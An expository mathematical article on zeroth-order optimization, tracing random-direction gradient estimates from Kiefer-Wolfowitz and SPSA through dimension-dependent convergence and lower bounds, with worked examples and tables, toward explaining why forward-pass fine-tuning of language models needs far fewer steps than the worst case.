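# Random-direction gradient estimates in high dimension, and why fine-tuning language models escapes the expected slowdown

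## Gradient estimates from function values, 1952 to 1992

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce a measure of its errors. The usual method computes derivatives, which describe how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter, and shifts all the parameters accordingly. Zeroth-order optimization does not use derivatives. Its most common form changes all the parameters slightly in a random direction, measures how much the error changes, and then moves the parameters along that line by an amount proportional to the change. Statisticians and engineers developed the idea from the 1950s to the 1990s, mostly for systems whose derivatives nobody could compute.

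In the worst case, methods that estimate gradients from function values take up to d times as many steps as ordinary training, where d is the number of parameters. In a large language model, d runs into the billions. Yet Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used such a method to train models of up to 66 billion parameters in 20,000 steps, about thirty times as many as they used for ordinary training on similar tasks. Researchers have been trying since then to explain why the slowdown was so much smaller than the worst case.

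### Loss, gradient and curvature

The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on some examples. For a language model, it is usually low when the model gives high probability to the correct next word. A forward pass evaluates the model and its loss once, without computing derivatives.

The gradient g is the list of the loss's d slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, replacing the parameters θ with θ − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step. The standard algorithm for computing g is backpropagation, which runs a forward pass, keeps the intermediate results, and works backwards from the loss through every layer. This yields all d slopes with roughly as much computation as a few forward passes. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a huge body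 of text and trains it further, for less time and on a much smaller set of examples, to do a particular task.

The two-parameter loss L = 5θ₁² + ½θ₂² shows why some losses are harder to descend than others. Its contour lines form a long valley, steep in the θ₁ direction and gentle in the θ₂ direction. At the point (1, 10) the gradient is (10, 10), so a gradient descent step with step size η = 0.1 lands on (0, 9). θ₁ has reached the bottom of the valley, but θ₂ has covered only a tenth of its distance and needs about twenty more steps to get down to 1. A larger η would speed up θ₂, but above 0.2 each step moves θ₁ across the valley to a point farther from the bottom than before. The loss may fall at first, but it eventually grows without limit.

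Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The Hessian H describes it with a d × d matrix of second derivatives, one for each pair of parameters. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In the valley, these directions are the two axes, and the eigenvalues are 10 and 1. Their sum, the trace, is 11. The curvature along any unit vector z is zᵀHz. A loss is smooth with constant ℓ if its gradient never changes by more than ℓ times the distance moved. For a twice-differentiable loss, this means that no eigenvalue of H exceeds ℓ in absolute value at any point. In the valley, ℓ is 10, and this largest curvature limits the learning rate.

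### One coordinate at a time

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, considered a statistician who wants to find the peak of an unknown curve in one variable and can only take noisy readings at points of her choice. Their procedure takes one reading a little to the right of the current guess and one a little to the left, then moves towards the higher. Turned round to find a minimum, the rule is

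θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − aₜ · [y(θₜ + cₜ) − y(θₜ − cₜ)] / cₜ

where y is a noisy reading, cₜ the width of the probe and aₜ the step size at step t. They proved that the guesses converge in probability to the right point if the curve has a single peak, is regular enough, and the two sequences shrink in a suitable way.

The conditions on those sequences contain a trade-off that every later method shares. Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi (2010), in *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, explain two of the conditions. The cₜ must go to zero so that the difference measures the slope at the current point and not an average over a wide interval, and the aₜ must sum to infinity so that the procedure can travel any distance from a bad start. A third condition, that the sum of aₜ²/cₜ² be finite, limits the noise, because dividing a noisy difference by a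 small cₜ magnifies the noise. Broadie and colleagues showed that this third condition is not needed for the mean-squared error to go to zero, as long as the aₜ go to zero.

*Multidimensional Stochastic Approximation Methods* (Blum, 1954) extended the Kiefer-Wolfowitz procedure to several variables. *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* (Cicek, Broadie and Zeevi) describes Blum's rule as taking one reading at the current point and one more after moving each coordinate alone, so a step in d variables takes d + 1 readings. The two-sided version takes 2d, which for a billion variables means two billion forward passes before the first update.

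### All coordinates at once

Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, cut the cost to two readings whatever the value of d. His method, SPSA, draws a random vector z, typically with every component +1 or −1 at the toss of a coin, and moves all the parameters together, once along z and once against it. Every component of the gradient estimate then reuses the same measured difference:

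ĝᵢ = [y(θ + εz) − y(θ − εz)] / (2ε zᵢ)

In 1975, Jacek Koronacki had already published a random-direction method that used random unit vectors. Chen, Duncan and Pasik-Duncan (1999), in *A Kiefer–Wolfowitz Algorithm with Randomized Differences*, therefore credit Spall with reintroducing the idea. They thought his convergence conditions were restrictive. For example, he assumed that the guesses stay within bounds, and they removed that assumption by resetting any guess that strayed too far.

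Spall proved that, in this setting, SPSA needs asymptotically the same number of steps as two-sided coordinate-wise differences, although each of its steps uses only 1/d as many loss evaluations. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) shows that, for equal mean-squared error in the parameters, the ratio of SPSA's loss evaluations to those of the coordinate-wise method tends to 1/d as both numbers grow. In a simulated controller for a wastewater plant, a neural network with 412 weights, the two methods reached very similar accuracy after the first few steps. Over 80 steps, SPSA used 160 loss evaluations and the coordinate-wise method used 65,920.

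This result compares SPSA with another noisy method in the limit of many readings, when both are close to the minimum, so it does not rule out a slowdown proportional to d in other settings. Near the minimum, the gradient is almost zero, so randomly mixing its components does little harm. The remaining error comes from noise in the readings, which affects each component of both estimates equally. Accordingly, the formula for the limiting variance in *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Stochastic Approximation* (Spall, 1997) depends on the noise and the curvature at the minimum, but not on the size of the gradient. The theorem does not guarantee the same result far from the minimum with nearly noiseless losses. It also does not show that SPSA matches methods that use exact gradients. Spall noted that, in the limit, the distance to the solution generally shrinks as t^(−1/2) for methods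 that measure gradients directly and as t^(−1/3) for those that use loss values.

### The two-point estimate

The form now in use multiplies by z where Spall divided by its components:

ĝ = [(L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)) / 2ε] · z

When each component zᵢ is ±1, dividing by zᵢ is the same as multiplying by it, since 1/zᵢ = zᵢ. The two differ when the components are normally distributed. Spall divides, so he had to exclude normal components, because a component near zero makes 1/zᵢ very large. Malladi and colleagues multiply, so they can draw each component from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

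By Taylor expansion, moving by εz changes the loss by ε(z·g) + ½ε²zᵀHz, and moving by −εz changes it by −ε(z·g) + ½ε²zᵀHz, each up to terms of order ε³. In the bracket, the starting loss and the curvature term cancel, and dividing by 2ε leaves z·g, the slope along z, with an error of order ε². The one-sided difference L(θ + εz) − L(θ) keeps the curvature term, so after division by ε it can miss the slope by as much as ℓε/2 for a direction of length 1. Gorbunov, Dvurechensky and Gasnikov (2018) derive this bound from smoothness alone in *An Accelerated Method for Derivative-Free Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*.

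So ĝ ≈ (z·g)z, whose i-th component is the sum over j of gⱼzⱼzᵢ. Because the components of z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product zⱼzᵢ averages to 0 when j and i differ and to 1 when they are the same, so the i-th component averages to gᵢ. This makes (z·g)z an unbiased estimate of g, meaning that its average over all random directions is exactly g. The two-point estimate ĝ is unbiased up to the ε² error, which vanishes as ε shrinks.

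Three parameters are enough to see this in numbers. Let L = θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² at θ = (2, 1, −0.5), where the loss is 5.25 and the true gradient is (4, 2, −1). Take ε = 0.1 and components of ±1. There are eight such vectors, but z and −z give the same estimate, which leaves four cases:

| z | L(θ + 0.1z) | L(θ − 0.1z) | Slope along z | Estimate ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 5.78 | 4.78 | 5 | (5, 5, 5) |
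| (1, 1, −1) | 5.98 | 4.58 | 7 | (7, 7, −7) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 5.38 | 5.18 | 1 | (1, −1, 1) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 5.58 | 4.98 | 3 | (3, −3, −3) |

None of the four estimates is close to the gradient, and the third has the wrong sign in two of its three components. Their average is exactly (4, 2, −1), because this loss is quadratic and its expansion has no terms beyond the second. Each estimate is useful by itself because its dot product with the true gradient is (z·g)², which cannot be negative. A small enough step against ĝ therefore never raises the loss, apart from the ε² error. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step using the third estimate lowers the loss from 5.25 to 5.18, while a step using the true gradient would lower it to 3.36. How much computation the method needs depends on how widely single estimates scatter around their average and how that scatter grows with d.

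The loss at θ, combined with the two probes, also gives the curvature along z. For the third direction, the curvature zᵀHz is (5.38 − 2 × 5.25 + 5.18) / 0.1² = 6. Its average over random z is the trace of H. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) uses the loss at θ to give less weight to sharply curved directions.

### Many directions per step, and evolution strategies

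The obvious remedy for a poor estimate is to average several. With n independent directions z₁, …, zₙ the estimate becomes

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [(L(θ + εzᵢ) − L(θ − εzᵢ)) / 2ε] · zᵢ

at a price of 2n forward passes. In the example, four well-chosen directions recovered the gradient with eight evaluations, whereas coordinate-wise differences would have needed six. Anyone who wants the full gradient at every step therefore gains nothing from random directions, and the saving depends on making progress with n far below d.

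Evolution strategies (ES) lead to the same formula from a different starting point. Ingo Rechenberg and others developed them in the 1970s as a search procedure modelled on natural selection. The procedure makes randomly mutated copies of a parameter vector, scores each copy, and combines the best into the next generation. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used a version of ES to train networks for simulated robots and Atari games in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Each step draws n normally distributed perturbations zᵢ, scores the perturbed copies θ + εzᵢ with a function F where higher is better, and moves θ in the direction (1/nε) Σᵢ F(θ + εzᵢ) zᵢ. This sum weights each perturbation by its copy's score, so θ moves more towards the perturbations that score well. The number of directions, n, is the population size.

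Salimans and colleagues also score each perturbation together with its mirror image. The pair contributes F(θ + εz)z − F(θ − εz)z, and dividing by ε and by the two evaluations gives [(F(θ + εz) − F(θ − εz)) / 2ε]z, which is the two-point estimate with a score in place of a loss. They note the equivalence with SPSA, which holds when the perturbations have equal spread in every direction and the scores are used raw. But in their own runs they replaced the scores with ranks to reduce the influence of outliers, and other evolution strategies, such as CMA-ES, adapt the shape of the distribution of perturbations.

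### Reasons to do without exact gradients

Backpropagation computes all d slopes with about as much computation as a few forward passes, so a method that uses two passes to get one slope needs some other advantage. For large models, the main one is that it uses less memory. Backpropagation has to store every layer's intermediate results until the backward sweep reaches them, and then the gradient as well. Adam, the usual optimizer, also stores running averages for every parameter. Chaubard and colleagues put the total for OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, at about 600 GB with Adam and about 60 GB with forward passes alone, for batches of eight texts of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). This kind of saving led Malladi and colleagues to try the method on language models.

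Some objectives have no useful derivative. The share of questions a model answers correctly stays constant under tiny parameter changes and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation gives no direction for improvement. Comparing function values a finite distance apart can still detect a change. Salimans and colleagues show that the average evolution strategies (ES) update is the gradient of the mean of F over normally distributed perturbations of θ. This mean is smooth even where F jumps.

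In other cases the function can only be queried. Attackers looking for inputs that fool an image classifier often see only its outputs, and *zeroth-order* methods are a common tool for them, according to *FZOO* (2025). Spall's own example was setting the traffic signals in a road network. Nobody has a reliable formula for how delays depend on the timing of every signal, but a city can shift all the timings slightly, observe the traffic, and adjust. He estimated that changing one signal at a time would take years or decades, while changing them all together would take several months.

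## Why one random direction loses a factor of the dimension, 2011 to 2017

The two-point estimate equals the gradient on average, but each training step uses a single draw. When d is large, a single estimate is almost all error, so only very small steps are safe. Between 2011 and 2017, mathematicians showed that with one random direction per step, the safe step is about d times shorter than in gradient descent. Their upper bounds on the number of steps are therefore about d times higher, and on some losses the method does need that many steps.

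### The angle between a random direction and the gradient

In a plane, a random direction is often fairly close to the gradient, but in high dimensions it is almost always nearly perpendicular to it. If we choose d perpendicular axes, one of them along the gradient, the squared cosines of the angles between any vector and these axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. For a random direction, each squared cosine has the same average, 1/d, so the cosine of the angle with the gradient is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 100 that is 0.1, which puts the direction about 6 degrees from perpendicular. For d = 7 billion, the size of a small language model, it is 0.000012, and the direction is within about a thousandth of a degree of perpendicular.

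Stich, Müller and Gärtner (2011), in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit*, prove that the squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient averages 1/d, where d is the number of parameters. The average is the same when the direction is a randomly chosen axis, so changing one random parameter at a time gives no better alignment on average than changing all of them together.

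The estimate (z·g)z lies on the line through z, so it is as close to perpendicular to the gradient as z is. It is also unbiased, so its component along the gradient must average |g|, the gradient's full length. A vector nearly perpendicular to g can have a component that large only if it is much longer than g.

### How long the estimate is

Let a be the component of z along the gradient g, so that z·g = a|g|, and let b be the rest of z. If the components of z are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so are its components along any other set of perpendicular axes. So a is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and b consists of d − 1 other such components, all independent of a.

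The estimate is a|g|z. Its part along the gradient, the signal, has length a²|g|, and its part at right angles, the noise, has length |a||b||g|. For a normal variable with variance 1, a² averages 1 and a⁴ averages 3, while |b|² averages d − 1. The squared signal therefore averages 3|g|² and the squared noise averages (d − 1)|g|². With E for the average over random directions, the total is

E|ĝ|² = (d + 2)|g|²

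The noise is therefore about √d times as long as the gradient. The formula is exact in the limit of a very small probe, where the slope along z is exact.

If the components of z are ±1 instead, |z|² is always d and the average squared length of the estimate is d|g|². In the three-parameter example from the previous section, the gradient (4, 2, −1) has squared length 21. The four possible estimates have squared lengths 75, 147, 3 and 27, which average 63, or 3 × 21.

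Averaging n independent directions leaves the mean at g and divides the error by n. For one direction, the mean squared error is (d + 2)|g|² − |g|² = (d + 1)|g|². For n directions,

E|ĝ|² = |g|² + (d + 1)|g|²/n = [(d + n + 1)/n] |g|²

The error is as large as the gradient itself until n reaches about d.

### How the noise limits the step

For a loss that is smooth with constant ℓ, every step from θ to θ − ηĝ obeys an inequality known as the descent lemma:

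L(θ − ηĝ) ≤ L(θ) − η(g·ĝ) + ½ℓη²|ĝ|²

The middle term is the drop due to the slope, and the last term is the most that curvature can add back. In gradient descent ĝ = g, and the right-hand side is then lowest at η = 1/ℓ, which guarantees a drop of at least |g|²/(2ℓ).

With a random-direction estimate, the middle term still averages η|g|², because the estimate is unbiased. The last term grows by a factor of d + 2:

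E L(θ − ηĝ) ≤ L(θ) − η|g|² + ½ℓη²(d + 2)|g|²

At gradient descent's learning rate of 1/ℓ, the predicted drop is |g|²/ℓ and the possible rise is (d + 2)/2 times as large. The right-hand side is lowest at η = 1/((d + 2)ℓ), where the guaranteed drop is |g|²/(2(d + 2)ℓ). Both the learning rate and the guaranteed drop per step are smaller than gradient descent's by a factor of d + 2. With n directions, the factor is (d + n + 1)/n.

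Moving at right angles to the gradient does not change the loss to first order, so the noise does harm only through curvature. That harm grows with the square of the step size, while the benefit grows in proportion to it, which is why a small enough step always helps on average and why the step has to be so small. The inequality also uses the largest curvature, ℓ, for every noise direction. This overstates the harm when most directions are much flatter, and later work exploits that case.

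Choosing a better step length does not remove the factor of d, because the random direction itself is poor. Stich and colleagues analysed a method called Random Pursuit, which draws a random line through the current point and moves to the lowest point on it. The slope along a unit vector is |g| times the cosine of its angle with the gradient, and the best step along that line lowers the loss by at least the squared slope divided by 2ℓ. The squared cosine averages 1/d, so even with a perfect line search the guaranteed drop averages |g|²/(2dℓ).

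### The equally curved bowl

The loss L = ½|θ|² has curvature 1 in every direction. Its gradient at θ is θ, so one gradient descent step with step size η = 1 reaches the minimum in any dimension d.

A random-direction step moves to θ − η(z·θ)z. Its average effect follows from the formula for E|ĝ|²:

E L(θ − ηĝ) = [1 − 2η + (d + 2)η²] L(θ)

The best learning rate is 1/(d + 2), and with it each step removes on average a fraction 1/(d + 2) of the loss. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, reducing the average loss a hundredfold takes about 4.6(d + 2) steps. That is about 4,600 steps for d = 1,000 and about 3 × 10¹⁰ for d = 7 × 10⁹, or roughly a thousand years at one step per second. The 20,000 steps that Malladi and colleagues used would lower the loss of such a bowl by about 0.0003%.

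Stich and colleagues ran several methods on this bowl with up to 1,024 parameters, 25 times each, until the loss had fallen to about two millionths of its starting value. Gradient descent took one step, Random Pursuit took about 13d, and the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's method, with a fixed learning rate of 1/(4(d + 4)ℓ), took about 30d. The calculation above gives almost the same numbers for the two random methods. The natural logarithm of the required reduction is 13.2, which gives 13.2d steps at the best learning rate. A learning rate four times smaller removes only 7/16 as much of the loss per step, which raises the count to about 30d.

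The factor of d also appears on a loss that links each parameter to its neighbours in a chain. With d = 64, Random Pursuit needed an average of 2,136 × 64 steps on this loss, while gradient descent with the same kind of line search needed 2,237.

### Steps and loss evaluations

Coordinate-wise differences use 2d evaluations per step to recover the gradient, so they take as many steps as gradient descent. A random-direction method uses two evaluations per step but, according to the descent lemma, takes d + 2 times as many steps. If gradient descent takes T steps, the totals are 2dT and 2(d + 2)T evaluations, which are nearly equal when d is large.

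Averaging n directions does not lower the total. It divides the number of steps by almost n while n is small, but each step then costs 2n evaluations. The product of 2n and (d + n + 1)/n is 2(d + n + 1), which is smallest at n = 1. On the bowl with d = 1,000, using the best learning rate in each case, a hundredfold reduction of the average loss costs:

| Method | Steps | Loss evaluations |
|---|---|---|
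| Random directions, n = 1 | 4,613 | 9,226 |
| Random directions, n = 10 | 464 | 9,280 |
| Random directions, n = 100 | 49 | 9,800 |
| Random directions, n = 1,000 | 7 | 14,000 |
| Coordinate-wise differences | 1 | 2,000 |

With n = 1,000, the evaluations take more computation because the random directions partly overlap, so a thousand of them do not cover the thousand dimensions evenly. Averaging can still save time if many machines evaluate the directions in parallel.

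Coordinate-wise differences do especially well here because an exact gradient solves the bowl in one step. With the 2,000 evaluations they need for that step, the method with n = 1 takes 1,000 steps and removes about 63% of the loss. But the n = 1 method makes some progress from the first pair of evaluations, whereas coordinate-wise differences make none until they have measured every slope.

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, asked how many random directions it takes to estimate a gradient as accurately as coordinate-wise differences do. By the error formula, the typical error falls to half the length of the gradient when (d + 1)/n = ¼, so n has to be roughly 4d, while the coordinate-wise method needs d slopes. Berahas and colleagues proved that the required number grows at least in proportion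 to d, and concluded that random directions offer no advantage in standard optimization methods. *Finite Difference Gradient Approximation* (2022) comes to a similar conclusion for general problems, but leaves open whether random directions are clearly better in some particular setting.

### Guarantees for whole training runs

The descent lemma covers one step, and adding up the drops in loss gives a bound for a whole run. The total drop cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Each step lowers the loss by at least |g|²/(2(d + 2)ℓ) on average, so after T steps the mean of |g|² over the run is at most 2(d + 2)ℓΔ/T. Getting the typical gradient below a length δ therefore takes at most 2(d + 2)ℓΔ/δ² steps, compared with 2ℓΔ/δ² for gradient descent.

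That argument works for any smooth loss, including those of neural networks, but it shows only that the gradient becomes small, and the loss may still be high. Assuming convexity gives stronger results. A loss is convex if it never curves downward along any straight line, and strongly convex if its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction. If the loss is strongly convex, |g|² is at least 2μ times the remaining gap to the minimum. By the descent lemma, each step then removes on average at least a fraction μ/((d + 2)ℓ) of the gap, compared with μ/ℓ for gradient descent. The bowl is the special case μ = ℓ = 1.

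Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, proved bounds for all these cases. He and Vladimir Spokoiny later published a revised version under the same title (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017). Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, added bounds for noisy problems. The table compares these results with those for methods that use gradients, omitting constant factors. R is the starting distance from the minimum, σ² is the variance of the noise in the gradient, and δ is the target, which is the remaining gap to the minimum loss for convex problems and the length of the gradient for non-convex ones.

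| Problem | Steps with gradients | Steps with one random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | ℓR²/δ | dℓR²/δ |
| Strongly convex | (ℓ/μ) log(1/δ) | d(ℓ/μ) log(1/δ) |
| Convex, accelerated | √(ℓR²/δ) | d√(ℓR²/δ) |
| Strongly convex, accelerated | √(ℓ/μ) log(1/δ) | d√(ℓ/μ) log(1/δ) |
| Non-convex | ℓΔ/δ² | dℓΔ/δ² |
| Convex, noisy | R²σ²/δ² | dR²σ²/δ² |
| Non-convex, noisy | ℓΔσ²/δ⁴ | dℓΔσ²/δ⁴ |

Accelerated methods combine each new step with the momentum of earlier ones. With gradients, they shrink the gap between a smooth convex loss and its minimum like 1/t² after t steps, compared with 1/t for plain gradient descent. Nesterov's random-direction version shrinks the gap like d²/t² in d dimensions. Because t is squared too, reaching the same gap takes d times as many steps. For convex losses with kinks, where the slope can jump, the factor in Nesterov's bound rises to d² if the method estimates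 slopes by finite differences.

The noisy rows are the closest to ordinary training, where each step uses a small batch of examples and even an exact gradient of the batch loss differs from the gradient of the full loss. Ghadimi and Lan let each method run for T steps, with well-chosen learning rates, and bounded the mean squared gradient at a step picked at random from the run. With batch gradients the bound is

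2ℓΔ/T + 2σ√(2ℓΔ/T)

and with random directions it is

24(d + 4)ℓΔ/T + 8σ√(2(d + 4)ℓΔ/T)

In a long run the second term dominates. It is proportional to √d and falls as 1/√T, so offsetting the √d takes d times as many steps. The batch noise gets this factor because the estimate multiplies the batch gradient, including its errors, by the same random vector.

Ghadimi and Lan assume that both loss evaluations in a step use the same batch, so their difference measures the slope of that batch's loss. If the two evaluations had separate errors, dividing by a small probe width would magnify them, as in the Kiefer-Wolfowitz procedure. With a shared batch, the bound falls with T at the same rate as for batch gradients, and the factor of d comes from using loss values instead of gradients.

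### What Nesterov's tests showed

Nesterov compared the methods on a chain-shaped loss like the one Stich and colleagues used. At the highest accuracy he tested for the plain versions, gradient descent took 7,654 steps and the random-direction method took about 31,055d, or about 4d times as many. The accelerated versions also differed by a factor of about 4d. Nesterov plausibly attributed the extra factor of 4 to his learning rate of 1/(4(d + 4)ℓ), which he kept because he had no proof that a larger one was safe.

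Finite differences added almost nothing to the slowdown. When he replaced the exact slope along each direction with a difference between two loss values, using a probe width of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, the count rose from 31,055d to 31,058d. The theory still requires the probe width to shrink as d grows, because a wide probe along a long random vector measures curvature as well as slope. For smooth convex losses, his bound on the probe width is proportional to √(δ/ℓ)/d.

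The bounds in the table are upper limits, so a particular loss may need far fewer steps. In *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) still call the factor of d reasonable in the worst case, because a gradient supplies d numbers and a loss evaluation only one. Ruling out a better method that avoids this factor would require a lower bound.

In 2011, Nesterov advised using random directions only where code for the gradient would be impossible or too much work to write. He also noted that memory limits rule out backpropagation in some applications. The same problem later made the method attractive for language models.

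## Lower bounds: what no method can avoid in the worst case, 2005 to 2017

The bounds of Nesterov and of Ghadimi and Lan are guarantees for particular methods, whereas a lower bound applies to every method that uses a given kind of measurement on a given class of losses. It shows that for each such method, some loss in the class keeps the error above a certain level after T steps. The method may choose its points in any way, remember all earlier values and do any amount of computation between measurements, because only the number of measurements is limited.

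Some methods make more sophisticated use of their measurements than random-direction methods do. Model-based methods, for example, fit a curved surface to earlier loss values to choose the next point. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (Chaudhry, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, the classical versions can need as few measurements as any other known derivative-free method, but it does not show that they need fewer.

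### One number per evaluation

Suppose the loss is linear, L(θ) = g·θ, and the gradient g is equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions. Each exact evaluation of the loss gives the component of g along one line, so m evaluations determine g in at most m dimensions, which on average hold a share m/d of its squared length. With d = 7 billion and m = 40,000, that share is about 0.0006%. The best direction a method can then choose lowers the loss about 0.24% as fast as the negative gradient would, since the relative speed is the square root of that share.

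Counting readings does not quite prove a lower bound, because a single exact reading can hold a lot of information. If each component of g were known to be +1 or −1, one exact reading at θ = (1, 1/3, 1/9, …) would reveal all d signs. Noise prevents this by blurring the later digits. Most of the theorems therefore assume noisy readings, and their results depend on whether the noise cancels when a method subtracts one reading from another.

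### One evaluation per step

*Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) studies bandit problems, in which a method sees only the loss at the point it chooses and the loss function can change after every reading. In the paper's example, a company decides every week how much to spend on each of d advertising channels and learns only its total profit. Performance is usually measured by regret, the total loss over T steps minus the total for the best single choice in hindsight. If the loss is convex and only its noise changes between steps, the average of the visited points has an expected error of at most the regret divided by T, so regret of order √T gives an error of order 1/√T.

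Their gradient estimate multiplies a random unit vector u by a single reading:

ĝ = (d/ε) L(θ + εu) u

The starting loss L(θ) cancels on average, because u and −u are equally likely, but it does not cancel in a single draw. With d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and a loss of about 5, the estimate has a length of about 500,000 even where the loss is flat. A larger ε shortens the estimate but averages the slope over a wider region. Flaxman and colleagues balanced these two effects and proved that the method's regret grows no faster than T^(5/6) for bounded convex losses. If the losses are also Lipschitz, meaning that their slope never exceeds some constant, the exponent falls to 3/4. Gradient descent with true gradients achieves √T. Leaving d aside, reaching an error δ on Lipschitz losses therefore takes on the order of 1/δ⁴ steps instead of 1/δ². These were upper bounds for one method, so they did not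 show that the gap was unavoidable.

### A second evaluation of the same loss

Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao (2010), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Bandit Feedback*, allowed two evaluations of each loss, at θ + εu and θ − εu. If the loss is G-Lipschitz, the two values differ by at most 2Gε, so the estimate's length is at most dG however small ε is. Regret over T rounds falls to order √T for convex losses and log T for strongly convex ones, the same orders in T as with exact gradients. The second evaluation is necessary for log T regret, because an earlier lower bound shows that regret of at least order √T is unavoidable with a single evaluation, even for strongly convex losses.

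Agarwal and colleagues concluded that two evaluations per step are almost as useful as knowing the whole loss, which is true of how regret depends on T. Their regret bounds for two evaluations still contained a factor of d², and they needed d + 1 evaluations per step to match the gradient bounds exactly.

### Noise that does not cancel

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved a lower bound for methods that use only loss evaluations with independent noise of variance σ². After T evaluations, the worst-case optimization error of any such method is at least a constant times √(dσ²/T), even for smooth and strongly convex losses. Methods that use noisy gradients reach an error of order 1/T on such losses. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many evaluations, but only twice as many gradients. Finite differences do not help, because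 the independent noise in the evaluations does not cancel. Jamieson and colleagues also noted that, without noise, methods that use only loss values match gradient methods up to a low power of d.

Their own method relies only on which of two points has the lower loss. Its error is of order √(d³σ²/T), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound's dependence on T but is larger by a factor of d. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, then found the exact dependence on d. The best possible worst-case error is of order d/√T for smooth, strongly convex losses and d²/T for quadratic ones. In both cases, the number of readings needed for a given error grows as d².

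### A loss with one unknown in each coordinate

Shamir's proof for quadratic losses uses the equally curved bowl from the previous section, with its lowest point moved from the origin to an unknown point c:

L(θ) = ½|θ|² − c·θ

Each coordinate of c is +s or −s, chosen by a coin toss, where s is small. The error at θ is ½|θ − c|², so each coordinate of θ with the wrong sign adds at least ½s² to the error. To reach a low error, a method must therefore get most of the d signs right.

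Each reading equals L(θ) plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 if θ is within a distance of 1 from the origin, and |θ|² if it is farther away. Flipping the sign of cᵢ changes the expected reading by 2sθᵢ. Statisticians measure how well a reading distinguishes the two cases by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the squared change divided by twice the noise variance. Adding this up over all coordinates gives

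2s²|θ|² / max(1, |θ|⁴)

which is never more than 2s². One reading thus supplies at most 2s² units of evidence about all the signs together, wherever the method takes it. A method can put all of this evidence into one sign by moving along that axis, but it then learns nothing about the others.

After T readings, the d signs share at most 2s²T units. Shamir proved that the expected number of wrong signs is then at least

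(d/2) · (1 − √(2s²T/d))

He chose s² = d/(4T), which makes the signs so hard to detect that any method gets at least 14% of them wrong on average. The expected error is then at least 0.018d²/T. For d = 1,000 and a million readings, s is about 0.016. Any method gets at least 146 signs wrong on average, and its expected error is at least 0.018, compared with 0.125 at the origin. A single exact gradient, θ − c, would reveal every sign.

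The bowl is hard because every coordinate has the same curvature and adds the same amount to the error, and the sign of one gives no information about the others. A method therefore cannot safely ignore any coordinate. If only k coordinates had unknown signs and the method knew which ones, it would need evidence about only k signs, and k would replace d in the bound. Later work on concentrated curvature studies losses where something similar happens.

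Shamir's rate of d²/T for quadratic losses falls faster than the 1/√T bound of Jamieson and colleagues, which also applies to quadratic bowls, because Shamir's setting allows readings far from the minimum. On a quadratic bowl, the change 2sθᵢ grows with distance from the minimum, so distant readings are more informative. Jamieson and colleagues excluded them by confining the search to a region that shrinks as T grows. For the wider class of smooth, strongly convex losses, Shamir used a bowl whose shape keeps the change at about s² in each coordinate everywhere. Distant readings are then no more informative than near ones, and the worst-case error rises to d/√T.

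### Two evaluations on the same batch

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved a lower bound for the case in which both evaluations use the same batch, as they can in language model training, correcting errors in the argument of a shorter version from 2012. They assume a convex loss, a search confined to a ball of radius R, and batch gradients whose mean squared length is at most G². After T steps, with T at least d, every method has a worst-case error of at least

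GR√(d/T) / 24

The two-point method's error is at most about 2GR√(d/T), which is within a constant factor of this lower bound. With batch gradients, the error is of order GR/√T.

The dimension penalty is a factor of √d in the error after a given number of steps, but a factor of d in the number of steps needed to reach a given error, as in Ghadimi and Lan's bound for noisy problems. On smooth convex losses without noise, the error bound for random-direction methods is proportional to d/T after T steps, so the penalty is a factor of d in both.

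Duchi and colleagues also hide one sign in each coordinate. The loss on an example x is x·θ, and each coordinate of x has mean +s or −s, depending on its hidden sign, with random scatter larger than s. Each pair of evaluations gives limited evidence about the d signs combined. The bound holds even though these losses are linear, so a lack of curvature is not enough to avoid it. All directions matter equally because the scatter is the same in every coordinate and the ball extends equally far in every direction.

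For runs shorter than d steps, the lower bound is GR/24 regardless of T. The starting error at the centre of the ball is GR/3 in this construction, so on average at least an eighth of it remains with any method. The runs of Malladi and colleagues were far shorter than d steps.

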